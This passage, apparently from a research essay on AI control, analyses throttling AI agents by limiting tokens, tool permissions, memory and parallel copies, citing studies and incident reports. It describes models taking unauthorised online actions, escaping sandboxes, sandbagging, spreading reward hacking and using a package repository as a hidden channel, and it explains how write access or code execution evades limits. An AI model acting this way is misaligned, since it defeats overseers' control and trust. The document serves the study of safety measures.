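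*An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposes a measure that Redwood adapted from researchers at Google DeepMind. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can perform without the information passing through something a person could read, such as a written token. Redwood wants AI companies to share information about it. For a developer planning to throttle a model, it would indicate how much thinking the model can do between one token and the next, which a token budget does not limit.

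How much this floor matters depends on how many hidden steps a dangerous act takes. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does a task badly, takes at most about three, while copying itself out of a data centre takes a great many. Nobody has measured either. If the guesses are roughly right, a tight token budget could help prevent an escape, but Astra could sabotage alignment research without writing down any of its plan.

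## Limits on tools and permissions

A token budget limits how long a model can work, but not how much each step can do. A command that deletes a training run's saved results may take only a dozen tokens. A model that can only write text to a person can't delete them itself, however long it thinks. For tasks that require acting on the world, withholding a tool can therefore reduce effective capability much more than cutting the budget does.

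### Affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, provide the clearest vocabulary for these limits. They define affordances as "the environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world available to an AI system". Examples include internet access and the ability to run code or prompt other AI systems. Permissions are a system's authorizations "to exercise its capabilities through the available affordances".

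A research agent that helps a team find out why training runs go wrong might be allowed to read the logs of the training cluster (the machines on which the laboratory trains its models). Its connection to the cluster is an affordance, and its right to read the logs is a permission. The same connection could carry a command to start a job, but the agent isn't permitted to send one. Stix and colleagues give a similar example of a system that can reach a social media site and may read posts but not publish them. They add that a system could also have permission to publish but be unable to reach the site, which would make the permission useless.

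To impose the rule against starting jobs, the team could write it into the agent's instructions, set the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to machines) to reject anything the agent submits, or copy the logs elsewhere every night and give the agent no connection to the cluster. An instruction affects only what the agent is inclined to do, so it doesn't reduce the agent's effective capability. The other two methods are throttling. The nightly copy is the safest because it leaves the agent no way to submit jobs, even if the scheduler is misconfigured. Such mistakes do happen, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a misconfigured test environment let Claude models reach the internet.

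When we measure effective capability, T should therefore list the actions that the surrounding software will actually carry out. We can write it as a set of pairs (a, r), where a is an affordance and r is something the agent can do with it. The log-reading agent has T = {(log store, read)}. An agent that could also start jobs would also have (scheduler, submit). A report that a model had "cluster access" could describe either agent.

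Besides affordances and permissions, the DAP framework of Stix and colleagues covers deployment context, which combines what a system is for with where it operates. They contrast a military system that only transliterates archive documents with one that helps to choose targets. A context is high-stakes if people can reasonably expect a malfunction to have severe effects, and if complexity or lack of time makes the malfunction likely to spread before anyone can respond. They put AI research and development in this category, along with critical infrastructure and the military, partly because AI that speeds up AI research could make capabilities grow very rapidly. Our agent therefore works in a high-stakes environment, although reading logs is a mild use.

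Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the framework, sets out what a deployer should ask about each part. For the agent, the first question is roughly whether it needs the connection to the cluster. It probably doesn't if last night's logs are good enough. The second is what else it could do with the connection. It might read other teams' logs, cancel their jobs or find a password that somebody's program printed by mistake. The third is whether it could talk people into giving it more access. For example, it might keep reporting that it would find the fault sooner if it could rerun the job. That may be true, and a researcher under pressure can't easily tell an honest request from a manipulative one.

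Stix and colleagues focus on access because experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, what smaller skills make them up and at what level they become dangerous. A deployer can remove an unnecessary affordance without settling these questions. This is an advantage, but it limits the framework's use for throttling. Following the framework shows that an agent has less access than it might have had, but not that the agent is capable enough to be useful but still safe.

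### A ladder of access

A developer might widen a research agent's access in roughly the order below. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment, and GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models.

| Access | Research it makes possible | What the log-reading agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Ideas, criticism, proofs, experiment plans, code for a person to run | Interpret excerpts that a researcher pastes in |
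| Offline document store | Literature reviews, comparisons with earlier work | Search all the logs and the team's old reports |
| Sandboxed code | Data analysis, software tests, small simulations | Find the step at which each of a thousand runs went wrong |
| Fixed allowance of GPU time | Training and examining small models | Reproduce the fault in a small model |
| Live web | Use of new papers, current documentation and public data | Check whether anyone else has met the same fault |
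| Write access to shared code | Improvements that other people's experiments use | Repair the training program |

If an agent can only exchange text with a person, that person must carry out every action. This slows the agent, because it waits for them to run each experiment and paste back the result, but it gives them a chance to notice something odd. They may still miss it, because people sometimes run code they haven't read properly. With a document store, the agent no longer depends on a researcher to guess which excerpts matter, but it is also exposed to text that nobody has checked, which may contain hidden instructions.

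The GPU-time allowance is the step most like a token budget, because the developer can set it to any number. Eight H100 chips running for one day provide 192 chip-hours. At about 10^15 operations per second per chip, the figure implied by Aguirre's rule of thumb, that is at most 7 × 10^20 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so training a billion-weight model on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20. The allowance would cover five such runs at full speed and perhaps two in practice. That is enough for a useful small experiment, but less than a thousandth of the 10^24 operations at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prohibit training.

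The same chips could also run a downloaded language model. At 2,000 tokens per second, they would produce more than 170 million tokens a day. The scaffold would not count these towards the agent's budget, which might be five million. A developer who grants GPU time has to count those tokens too, or keep other models' weights out of the sandbox.

Live web access lets an agent act as well as read, because an ordinary browser that can load a page can usually submit a form on it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) mentions a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A developer can avoid this by giving the agent a stored copy of the web, which lets it read much of the same material without being able to act on live websites.

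An agent with write access to shared code can get around other limits. If it isn't allowed to start jobs on a cluster but can edit the training program, its changes will run with a researcher's permissions the next time that researcher starts a job. Requiring a person to approve each change partly restores the limit, but only as far as the reviewer understands the change.

### Why the steps are coarse

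Developers can't adjust tool access as finely as a token budget, which they can cut by as little as 1%. Permissions provide some intermediate settings, such as read-only access or a list of approved websites, but someone has to think of each one and work out what it allows. Small changes in access can also have very large effects. An agent that can't run any experiment will fail at every task that requires one, and giving it permission to run code makes a large share of those tasks possible at once.

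This coarseness has an advantage at the upper edge of the band. If every way of completing a task q needs an action that is missing from T, then

p(q | W, B, T, M, N) = 0 for every budget B.

The token caps in AISI's experiments did not come close to this. Premise 1 is therefore easier to satisfy with tools than with tokens, at least for tasks that consist of taking an action. The word "every" is still hard to satisfy, because an agent with no route to the scheduler can ask a researcher to start the job. The equation is also of little use for tasks that consist of working something out, such as designing a weapon or planning an attack for someone else to carry out. A tool is often just a convenience for those tasks, and a strong enough model may manage without it.

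Code execution is the hardest permission to define, because code can do the work of so many other tools. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese technology site's article about OpenAI's training environments, points out that a running program may read files, start other programs or send a request to a web address. Taking away an agent's browser therefore achieves very little if the agent can still run code on a machine with an open internet connection, because it can write a short program that fetches web pages. Adding the pair (interpreter, run) to T adds every action that a program could perform from inside that environment.

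For the log-reading agent, the contents of the sandbox therefore matter more than the list of tools. The team might let it run code just to search the logs faster. If the sandbox also contains a researcher's login details for the cluster, the agent can start a job with a few lines of code, even though nobody gave it a tool for that. If the sandbox contains only a copy of the logs and has no connection to anything else, running code gives the agent more computing power but no new way to affect the cluster. The code should still have its own limit on processor time, because the token budget doesn't cover what a program computes.

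Stix and colleagues also worry that letting a system run code reduces oversight. A system with permission to run arbitrary code can do so without its user's knowledge, so in practice there is no longer a person in the loop. The team could read each program before it runs, but this would soon become impractical with an agent that writes hundreds of them a day. It could instead offer a fixed menu of functions, such as plotting one run or comparing two, so that it knows what each function does. But much of the reason for using a strong model is that it might think of an analysis the menu doesn't include.

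### Measuring what a tool adds

Stix and colleagues argue that a system's affordances partly determine how close it comes to its maximum capability, but they don't measure the effect. AISI's feedback experiment suggests that running code helps models partly by letting them check their work. It can't show how many points running code added, because the benchmarks it compared also differ in subject and difficulty.

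A direct way to measure a tool's effect is to run the same model on the same tasks with and without it. The token budget for the whole task should be the same in both conditions, since a model with a tool often takes more steps and part of its gain may come from the extra tokens. With thinking disabled, a model may use a code interpreter as scratch paper, as Claude Opus 4.5 did, so the measured gain would include improvement that ordinary written reasoning could have produced. A model with a search tool may find a published benchmark's answers online, which would make web access look more useful than it is for research, where the answer doesn't exist yet.

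An average score is also the wrong measure for checking that a model stays below the upper limit of safe capability. Suppose that removing a coding tool lowers success on a hundred tasks from 60% to 45%. The tool might have made every task slightly easier, or it might have been essential for fifteen tasks and irrelevant to the rest. In the second case, removing it makes those fifteen tasks impossible for the model, as the developer needs if some of them resemble steps towards a catastrophe. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs results on individual tasks, with enough attempts at each to distinguish a very low success rate from zero.

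### Choosing what to withhold

The usual starting point is the principle of least privilege, which Stix and colleagues take from computer security. Under this principle, a system should have only the permissions its task requires. This works well for narrow tasks. For example, an agent that only reads logs doesn't need permission to start jobs. The principle is harder to apply to open-ended research, because researchers often find out what they need halfway through. A team could start the agent with too little access and add permissions when it gets stuck, but the team would then learn what the agent needs largely from the agent's own requests, and the agent might have a reason to exaggerate.

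*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* proposes choosing restrictions by working back from a model's mistakes. The deployer tests the model on questions that resemble its intended work. For each wrong answer, the deployer imagines the model acting on it and identifies the affordances and permissions that would let the action cause harm. The deployer then restricts those, while leaving the model able to carry out the correct action. The paper demonstrates the method on one question about derivative security classification, the marking of new documents that reuse classified information. The method is meant to complement others, including threat modelling and tests of the model as an agent.

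For the cluster, a test question might describe a run whose error rate has suddenly jumped and ask the agent what to do. The correct answer is to report the step at which the jump began and suggest a cause. One wrong answer is to restart the run with different settings, which would require permission to submit jobs. Another is to delete old logs to free disk space, which would require permission to write to the log store. The team can withhold both permissions without preventing the agent from answering correctly.

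A deployer can generate the evidence for this method in an afternoon, and it may reveal harmful actions that nobody would have thought to list. The method is much better suited to honest mistakes than to deliberate harm. A model that intended to misuse its access could answer every test question correctly, and a very capable model might make too few mistakes to learn from. The example is also unusually favorable to the method, because the right answer needs only permission to read. If the correct next step were to rerun the job with one setting changed, the right and wrong answers would need the same permission, and the method would not help the deployer decide whether to grant it. Alignment research includes many tasks like that, which is one reason to doubt that tool limits are always more selective than token limits.

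### The move offline in October 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up live web access for part of their work in October 2026, after incidents in which models took unauthorised actions online. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October, but does not say what replaced it. Southern (2026) also reports the cut in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

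OpenAI announced a similar change on 23 October, covering all training of its most advanced models. According to Constantin, these models now browse and search a cached copy of the web, and OpenAI intends to keep the rule until better safeguards are in place. Huxiu reports that OpenAI saved and indexed a large number of web pages so a model can practise searching real content without a live connection, and that the models can still use a browser, run code and operate a computer. Each task's authorization determines which tools, files and services they get. For example, a model whose task needs one group of files is allowed to open only the folder that contains them. Agents with permission to work together can share only specified resources.

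This setup, which removes live web access and narrows permissions for the remaining tools, is close to the framework that Stix and colleagues recommend. The isolation is incomplete because, as Constantin notes, tests still need some outside connections to run and to let people watch them.

A cached web lacks anything published since the copy was made, any page that nobody saved, and anything that requires an exchange, such as requesting a dataset or asking a programmer about a bug. The log-reading agent would lose very little on most days, because its evidence is internal. It would lose more if the fault came from a software library whose makers had described the problem online after the copy was made.

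It is harder to say how much these limits hinder research, and Constantin gives no figure for OpenAI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that tighter security in research environments required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. At Anthropic, security work had taken staff away from their usual jobs before the October change, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before going back. These reports describe the burden of building and checking secure environments. They don't measure how much worse a research agent performs when its copy of the web is a few weeks old, which is the drawback that matters most for throttling.

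The two changes also differ from throttling a research assistant. Anthropic's change applies to evaluations, while OpenAI's applies to both training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in these settings may not have finished their safety training. A model that practises on stored pages still learns to search and browse, so it is not obviously less capable, and it could use those skills as soon as someone connected it to the live web.

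OpenAI's choices suggest that a laboratory finds code execution harder to give up than live web access. After its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI later restored code execution in a more limited and secure way, assessing individual workloads before letting them resume. By late October, its models in training could run code again but still had no live web access.

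## Limits on memory and on parallel copies

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next unless the scaffold gives it the text again. An agent can work for a week, and a hundred agents can share a project, only because software carries information between calls, using memory over time and communication between copies. Limiting memory or communication restricts how much work can be combined, even if each call keeps its full token budget and all its tools.

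### Four kinds of memory

The context window is the shortest-lived kind of memory. When an agent's history no longer fits, the scaffold can drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary, which developers call compaction. Notes last longer because an agent can read them in later sessions. A shared store holds notes, code or results that several agents can read and add to. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, also counts a model's weights as memory, but throttling doesn't change those.

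A developer can limit each kind of memory separately. Without compaction or notes, the log-reading agent has to find the fault in a training run within one context window. With compaction, it can continue for days, but everything it knows about the first day comes from its own summaries. If the team deletes the agent's notes every night, it starts each morning without a list of possible causes. Without a shared store, it can't find out that another copy explained the same fault last week.

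The M in the definition of effective capability should therefore cover every place where an agent can write something that a later call can read, including places that don't look like memory, such as code comments and file names.

### Cutting the history short

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how compacting an agent's history affects its ability to finish a task. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts and interrupted a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. A model compressed the history to about a tenth of its length, and the agent continued with only this summary. It was allowed as many further actions as the successful run had taken after that point. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across the twelve models that wrote summaries, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus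 5.

The strict limit on actions probably explains part of this drop, since even an agent with its full history might sometimes need a few more steps than it did the first time. Cutting histories of this size to a tenth is also severe. The complete runs averaged between 9,000 and 123,000 tokens depending on the type of task, so most would have fit into a modern context window without compaction.

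The effect depended on where the agent's progress was stored. On questions that required searching the web, success fell from 52.9% after an early cut to 34.6% after a late one. On software repairs, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because much of the progress was already in the code. After a late cut, an agent with no history and no summary finished 71.9% of the repairs if it could continue from the half-repaired program, but 15.6% if it had to start from the original. Deleting an agent's conversation while leaving its files in place may therefore do little to limit its memory.

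Summaries caused two kinds of failure. If a summary left something out, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of actions. The agent also tended to stop too early when a summary presented a tentative finding as settled. This second failure is worse for research because it produces a confident wrong answer. For example, the log-reading agent might note on Monday that a high learning rate could have caused the fault, then read in its summary on Tuesday that the learning rate did cause it.

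Repeated work also uses up the token budget. In *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents for long command-line tasks, 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed because two settings were mismatched. The agents were left with only a short fragment of their history, so they redid finished work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. Short memory can thus make a token cap more restrictive, although each turn uses fewer tokens when there is less history to reread.

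The effect of a memory limit also depends on how the scaffold deletes text. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) tested two software agents by deleting parts of their reasoning and tool output. With 25% of both deleted, Mini-SWE-agent solved 69 tasks if the deletion came after a delay but only 31 if it came immediately. At 75% deletion, Mini-SWE-agent solved 14 fewer tasks when it lost tool output, while the other agent, Trae, got stuck in loops in 41 to 60 of its runs. A developer who measures the effect of a memory limit with one scaffold can't assume it will be the same with another.

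Removing an agent's organised memory altogether can also greatly reduce its performance. In *HyMem* (2026), removing the memory-management component reduced the success rate by 9.0 percentage points on a web-research benchmark and by 18.6 on GAIA, a test of general assistants. A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), cites a larger effect on MemoryArena, whose tasks depend on one another and run over several sessions. Agents with an active memory system completed more than 80% of the tasks, compared with roughly 45% for agents that relied on a long context window alone. MemoryArena's tasks are designed to require memory, so the difference would be smaller on ordinary work.

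These results support premise 1 for long tasks, but more memory doesn't always mean more capability. *The Horizon Gap* describes tests in which agents became less reliable as irrelevant past sessions accumulated alongside the useful evidence, well before the memory store was full. A crude memory limit that happens to remove irrelevant sessions could make a model more capable.

### What a researcher loses when an agent starts afresh

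In *LabBook*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a research agent with something like a scientist's notebook. After each experiment, the agent rewrites a document that covers the ideas it has tried, the details that determined their results, the lessons it drew and the most useful direction still open. A separate log keeps every program and its full results. The agent can retrieve up to five items from the log before writing the next program.

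Yuan and colleagues compared this agent with three systems that evolve programs by showing the model only a few selected earlier ones. On 49 open-ended computing problems, the agent with the notebook generally found better solutions for the same money. With one underlying model, it spent about 24 cents per problem to pass the final score of a rival, AdaEvolve, which spent 35 cents. With another model, it spent 42 cents to AdaEvolve's 82. The systems also differ in ways unrelated to record-keeping, so the results don't show how much of the saving came from the notebook or the log.

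A researcher whose assistant starts afresh each day has to keep such a record for it. Suppose the log-reading agent spends Monday ruling out a faulty chip and a corrupted data file. On Tuesday it will check both again unless somebody tells it not to. The researcher can write a handover note, but only about what the agent reported, so anything odd that the agent noticed on Monday but didn't think worth mentioning is lost.

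The loss from erasing memory is smaller when the agent moves on to a new problem. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five research agents sequences of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One version of each agent kept its conversation and files from problem to problem, while the other started fresh each time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents that kept their memory led by an average of 24.0 points on a common scale from 0 to 100. At the deadline they led by 1.2 points, and only two of the five still outscored their reset versions.

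Qin and colleagues also compared agents given relevant notes, shuffled notes or none. Relevant notes changed how the agents began and what they tried, but did not consistently improve their final results. The experiment was limited because most comparisons used a single pair of runs, and because an agent that can solve a problem from scratch in half an hour has little need for memory by the end. A problem that takes several weeks is more like the tasks in MemoryArena, where losing memory hurt performance.

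A developer can use this difference by resetting an agent between projects instead of every night. The agent then keeps what it needs for its current project, but can't build on earlier ones unless it left itself notes somewhere the reset missed. The drawback is that each new project starts more slowly.

Developers can also delete selected memories. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents explored a simulated world for 30 hours and recorded what they learned in files. One of their later goals was to build as many towers as possible. The world began with enough blocks for only two, but an agent could make more by throwing a rock hard enough to break it. When the experimenters erased every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on three other goals did not change.

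That limit is unusually precise, but it works only for knowledge the agent keeps in files. A model that learned in training how to attack a network would still know how after someone erased its notes. An agent might also relearn what was erased, since almost all of the 13 agents in the simulated world had discovered the rock trick for themselves.

### How repeated attempts add up

A developer can use extra copies to make separate attempts at one task, to divide a task among them, or to work on unrelated tasks. A cap on the number of copies affects each use differently.

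When parallel copies work on separate tasks, the chance of success on each task stays the same. More copies finish more tasks and could together do the work of many researchers, but they also create more occasions for something to go wrong. Suppose one task in 10,000 leads an agent to do something seriously harmful. Fifty copies that each finish 20 tasks a day would then cause such an incident about every ten days. Capping the number of copies makes these incidents less frequent without making any copy less capable.

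Separate attempts at the same task raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of them fail. A model with a 20% chance per attempt has an 89% chance over ten attempts. This makes the upper edge of the band much stricter. A model that fails at a dangerous task nineteen times in twenty has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 99.4% chance in a hundred.

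For small probabilities, the total risk over k attempts is close to k times the risk per attempt. To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1% over a thousand attempts, a developer needs a model whose chance of causing one is below about 1 in 100,000 per attempt. With ten attempts, the limit is about 1 in 1,000.

The formula can also overstate the benefit of repeated attempts. It holds for a single task with a known p, but developers usually have an average over many tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the others. Its average is still 20%, but ten attempts at each task would solve only about 50% of them instead of 89%, because repetition doesn't help with the other half.

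Copies of one model are especially likely to get stuck at the same point. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents began building a game together, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. In another, each agent was free to make anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate.

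Another condition is that somebody can recognise a success, which is often hard in research. Hariri and colleagues point out that an incomplete checker can let through more false positives as the number of attempts grows. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers. A thousand attempts would have a 63% chance of including a correct answer, but about 50 wrong answers would also pass.

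Failed attempts at dangerous tasks may also alert someone. If a model makes its attempts one after another, and each failure has a probability c of being noticed and ending the series, its chance of eventual success can't exceed

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, half of all failures are noticed, and the model is stopped at the first noticed failure, its overall chance of success can't exceed 33%, however many attempts it could otherwise make. This protection is much weaker when copies act simultaneously, because many attempts may be under way before anyone can respond to the first. Capping how many copies run at once therefore matters even if the total number of attempts stays the same.

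### One long attempt or ten short ones

Extra attempts normally use extra tokens, so it is hard to tell which of the two raised the success rate. McFadyen and colleagues separated them by dividing a fixed token budget among ten attempts instead of using it all on one. They reused their existing runs, treating the first tenth of each as a short attempt, and counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it.

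| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts begin to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.417 | 0.606 | about 219,000 tokens |
| HealthBench | 0.501 | 0.784 | about 23,000 |
| FrontierMath | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23–30 million |

Splitting the token budget across several attempts helped most on the two question-answering benchmarks, where an attempt needs few tokens and the model has no tools. On the other three, each attempt needs more tokens to make progress, so splitting helped only near the largest budgets tested, and one long attempt did better below them. Capping copies at one would therefore do little to reduce a model's performance on tasks like these three if the total token budget stayed the same.

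The results for Humanity's Last Exam also show how much the repeated-attempts formula can overestimate success. The average model could already answer roughly 30% of the questions with 64,000 tokens, and each short attempt had 500,000. The formula would predict at least 97% over ten attempts, but the models reached 61%. Evidently, each model kept getting many of the same questions wrong.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting their budget into separate attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although this comparison covers only twelve problems. If the trend continues, limiting the number of attempts will reduce newer models' performance less than limiting the length of each attempt. The number of copies still matters a great deal if each one gets its own full budget, since ten copies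 with ten million tokens each can use a hundred million in total. A developer should therefore cap the total across all copies, as B does in the definition of effective capability.

### When teams do better than one agent

Agents in a team can divide the work, criticise each other's reasoning and pass on what they find. But they also use tokens on messages, and no agent has all the information. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using a matched computing budget. In one kind, agents worked alone and the system combined their results. In the other three, agents reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both.

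Teams did best on financial analysis, where one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. A single agent scored 0.349 and a team with a coordinator scored 0.631, an improvement of 81%. On a planning task in Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. One agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among its members and wasted much of its budget on discussing them.

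Across all six benchmarks and four kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended not to help once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. On software repairs, where most of the models exceeded that threshold, all four kinds of team did slightly worse than one agent. The models are now more than a year old, and stronger ones will pass 45% on more kinds of work. But even stronger models may still be well below 45% on difficult open research, so a team has more room to help there.

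Teams can also achieve more than separate attempts. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had three models use a small set of problems to develop strategies for working together, then tested them on new problems. Across five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the team averaged 66.7%. Its strongest member scored 48.8% alone and 58.7% when given about as much compute as the whole team. Always choosing the best of the members' separate answers would have given 59.0%, so some of the team's correct answers came from the discussion.

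On one competition problem, all three models first gave wrong answers. One had the central idea but counted incorrectly, another corrected the count, and the third checked the argument. A ban on communication would prevent this kind of gain, but a cap on the number of attempts would not. However, this team combined models from three companies, each with different weaknesses, and copies of one model would gain less from communicating. Across eight benchmarks, the team's advantage over its best member was also largest where it could tell correct reasoning from incorrect, as in mathematics. In alignment research, it is often not possible to do this.

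Discussion sometimes makes a group perform worse than its best-informed member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams fell short of their expert member by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when they knew who the expert was. They compromised instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams compromised more. Anthropic gave the four agents in each group different sets of facts about a decision, and the facts they had in common pointed to the wrong choice. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

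Searching for security flaws suits a team better, because agents can search different places without depending on each other. Anthropic gave 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and 15 software projects to examine. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned to one part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were in code that the separate agents had not searched. In the code that both searched, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw.

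Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from choosing where to look. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so stopping the agents from communicating would have changed which flaws they found, but its effect on their efficiency is less clear. A ban on communication may not be enough to throttle research AI, because separate copies can still do a lot of dangerous work if it divides easily.

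Newer models may also get more out of working together. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a game, two older models merged fewer of their code changes as the groups grew. Agents running later models avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running the most recent model, Claude Sonnet 5, both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes. The finished games were all bad, so better coordination had not yet improved the results.

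### Limiting contact as well as number

Communication can also spread bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents were told not to write special code to get past the tests, and to report a task if they couldn't complete it as specified. An agent that wrote such code anyway counted as cheating.

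When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In a later experiment, teams shared a record of their members' code, with anything that passed the visible tests labelled "accepted". When the record included an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Vaid then varied the label on the same code and found that agents copied it much more often when it was labelled "accepted".

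Even when a reviewer rejects bad work, other agents can learn to cheat from it if they can still read it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats in the record cheated anyway. The agents seem to have taken the rejection label partly as permission, and the code itself showed them how to pass a test that honest work always failed.

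The larger experiments suggest that exposure to a cheating agent's work matters more than the number of agents. When agents in teams of 256 had an empty record, 2 out of 159 cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Without any labels on the code, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

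Contact between agents can also spread warnings. When honest agents in these networks pointed out the faulty test, only 12% of agents were cheating by the end, instead of 30%. The timing of warnings mattered in a separate experiment, where 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted in the record.

Limiting memory also helps. After seeing an accepted cheat in the record for one problem, 70% of agents cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record was also empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Starting a new session therefore removed most of the effect while still letting the agent pass on its notes.

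Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But if a laboratory runs many copies of a susceptible model as a research team, one bad shortcut could reach most of the team. Since the copies would then agree with each other, comparing their results would not reveal the problem.

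A developer who wants several opinions on a result can keep the copies apart and compare their answers only at the end. Leaving out a chat tool is not enough to keep them apart. Pappu and colleagues recount that agents in OpenAI's tests in July 2026 used a software package repository as a message board. For work that has to be shared, Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading.

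## Choosing a setting from measurements

The second premise of the argument for throttling is that developers can find a setting inside the band. A token budget makes the best example, because it can take any value and a developer can try to calculate the right one. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a danger threshold, such as the longest hacking task the model may be able to complete.
2. Measure the model's capability curve on tasks of that kind.
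3. Read off the largest budget at which the model stays below the threshold.
4. Subtract a margin for error.

The developer also needs a curve for research tasks, to check that the model is still useful at the budget that remains. If it isn't, no budget is both safe and useful for that combination of tools, memory and copies, and the developer has to try another combination.

The second step doesn't require a separate test at every budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents that attack and defend computer systems, favours imposing lower budgets on completed runs, so that every budget is compared on the same runs. The developer should still repeat the tests with the chosen cap in force, in case the model plans better when it knows the limit. The study also shows why the tasks must resemble the danger in question. Success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with the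 budget, but on a test of defensive work the runs that spent more did not necessarily do better.

### A worked example

AISI has published enough figures for a rough calculation. It estimates time horizons at an 80% success rate for its short hacking challenges. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. Suppose that the horizon h follows a power law in the budget B between those two points:

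h(B) = h₁ · (B / B₁)^m, where m = ln(h₂ / h₁) / ln(B₂ / B₁)

The horizon rose sixfold when tokens increased twentyfold, so m = ln 6 / ln 20, or about 0.60. Halving the token cap multiplies the horizon by 2^−0.60, cutting it by about a third. If the developer's threshold is a two-hour task, the largest safe budget is 2.5 million × 3^(1/0.60), or nearly 16 million tokens.

AISI estimates a horizon for frontier models of roughly 2 hours at the smaller budget and 14 hours at the larger one. The same method gives m ≈ 0.65. Only the first and last rows of the table are AISI's estimates. The other rows are calculated from the power law.

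| Cap (million tokens per task) | Horizon of the one recent model (hours) | Horizon at the frontier (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 15.7 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| 25 | 2.6 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 14.0 |

A cap that limits the first model to two-hour hacking tasks therefore allows the frontier model to do tasks of about 6.6 hours. A developer who upgraded the model and kept the old cap would have more than tripled the length of hacking task the model could do.

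This is only an illustration, because a power law can fit any two points perfectly. If each doubling of the budget instead added the same number of minutes, the curve through the same two points would reach two hours at about 8 million tokens, half the cap that the power law gives. A developer would need measurements at several budgets near the intended cap to know which curve fits better.

### How large a margin

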